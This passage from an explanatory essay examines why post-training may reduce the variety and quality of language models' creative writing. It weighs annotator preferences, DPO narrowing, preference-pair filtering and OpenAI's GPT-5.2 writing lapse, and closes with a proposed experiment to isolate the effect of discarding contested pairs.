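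Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a line of phone cases with the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

These figures have no matched human baseline. Randomly paired answers are far less similar, but most of those pairs answer different requests. Fifty people describing the same phone case would also overlap, by an unknown amount. Jiang and colleagues caution that the causes are unclear because companies keep their training details private. They suggest shared data sources or training on other models' output as possible explanations. A filter on hard-to-judge prompts could contribute, but the measurements provide no evidence of one.

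*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that as models get larger and go through post-training, their stories become more like individual human stories, but as a group they vary less than human stories do. Showing a model all the previous stories before it wrote the next one made little difference to overall variety.

A shortage of creative training data does not adequately explain why at least one model writes repetitive stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) prompted four models for a total of 20,000 stories. Half had a lighthouse, a quarter had someone called Elias, and 88% contained at least one of 11 recurring words. One model was from the OLMo family, whose training data they could search. OLMo 3's post-training set contained 78,958 stories, including plenty of fan fiction and adult material, and fewer than 4% of them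 used any of the 11 words.

The recurring words were more common in the later stages, appearing in 3.0% of the stories for imitation, 8.0% of those for DPO and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, and so settle on the safest stories, but they have not tested this. They counted only the preferred story in each preference pair. Counting the rejected stories too would show whether the labels themselves favour lighthouses.

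### Rival explanations for the loss of variety

An alternative explanation is that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, as research cited in *Narrative Flattening* argues. Their labels would then teach a model to write conventionally, however many creative prompts the training set contained. This fits the narrowing during DPO. It doesn't directly explain the losses during imitation, which come before any preference labels, unless the example answers came from models that had already learned the same preference.

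The training objective may also narrow the range of a model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues cite research showing that the objective used in reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift itself favours a single kind of answer. In the earlier DPO calculation, training with a weak penalty similarly turned a 60–40 split among readers into 98% river metaphors. Perfectly balanced data would not prevent this narrowing.

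Both explanations can be true alongside a filter, and the filter would make both effects stronger. Suppose a developer keeps a pair only if k judges agree, and each judge independently picks the river with probability p. The surviving labels then favour the river by odds of (p / (1 − p))^k, and the ideal DPO policy reaches

(river / weaver) after training = (river / weaver) before training × (p / (1 − p))^(k/β)

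Requiring three judges to agree therefore has the same effect as cutting the penalty β to a third. With p at 0.6 and β at 0.5, a policy that started out even would write about rivers 69% of the time without the filter and 92% of the time with it. Discarding contested pairs can thus reduce variety even on the prompts that remain, and restoring the original proportions of each kind of task would not undo that loss. The size of the effect is uncertain because real judges are not independent and real training stops short of the ideal.

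### Effort, and the case of GPT-5.2

Slower improvement is the hardest of the three effects to establish because there is no common scale for comparing progress across tasks. For example, a gain of eight points on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with a gain of 20 points in a win rate. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and code to reliable rewards from programs, and say that models optimised without such a check tend to write fluent but poor text. If they are right, writing would lag even if developers kept every creative prompt, because its reward would still be less reliable.

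Developers may also just work harder on other things. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a question about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

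This is good evidence that a leading developer's models can get worse at writing while they get better at technical work. But Altman was describing a choice of priorities. He did not say that OpenAI had filtered out writing prompts or that judges had disagreed about them. A company could neglect writing even with a balanced training set, for example by choosing between candidate models on their coding scores.

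The decline in writing quality seems to have been brief. In March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced stronger writing and printed two poems, one from an older model and one from the new one, about a Philadelphia mailman's last day at work. The older model's poem ends on "the tenderness of leaving a life built one small delivery at a time". The newer one is more concrete, with a chipped blue rail and "postcards with beaches he never saw". Both poems have leaning rowhouses, an unusually light load, a neighbour who waves and a last stop where the poem turns to the man's hands. The newer poem is arguably better but has the same idea, although one pair chosen by the company proves very little.

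The review *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* reports that many users also found the next model's writing much better. By April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) again led with code, research, data analysis and documents. User reports and one pair of poems do not measure writing quality, but a quick recovery would fit a lapse of attention better than a lasting limit on what models can learn.

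### An experiment that would isolate discarding

None of these experiments removes prompts because judges disagree about them. Yin and colleagues come closest, but they chose the task mix themselves, and their chat prompts include easy ones as well as contested ones. A filter simultaneously changes the amount of data, the mix of tasks and the kind of pair left within each task, so a useful experiment has to separate these changes.

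The earlier example, in which 438 of 600 factual pairs and 112 of 400 creative ones passed the filter, shows how. The 112 creative survivors are enough for a set of 280 pairs with the original 60–40 mix, so the developer could build four training sets of that size:

| Set | How the developer picks pairs within each kind of task | Factual | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At random from all pairs | 168 | 112 |
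| B | At random from all pairs | 223 | 57 |
| C | At random from pairs that passed the filter | 168 | 112 |
| D | At random from pairs that passed the filter | 223 | 57 |

The same judge would label every pair. Comparing A with B would show the effect of the tilted mix alone, A with C the effect of losing contested pairs, and A with D the combined effect without a difference in size. A fifth run on all 1,000 pairs would show the effect of having less data. A real experiment would need many thousands of pairs and several training runs per set, since small differences between single runs could be due to chance.

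Each of the three possible harms needs its own test. For quality, researchers would ask readers to compare single pieces of writing without telling them which model wrote each. For variety, they would have each model answer the same prompt many times, then check whether its answers vary as much as pieces by different people. For speed, they would repeat both tests at several points during training.

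If B produced worse or narrower writing than A but C did as well as A, the mix would be the cause, and a quota for creative prompts should fix the problem. If C also fell short, a quota would not be enough, because it does not restore the close pairs.
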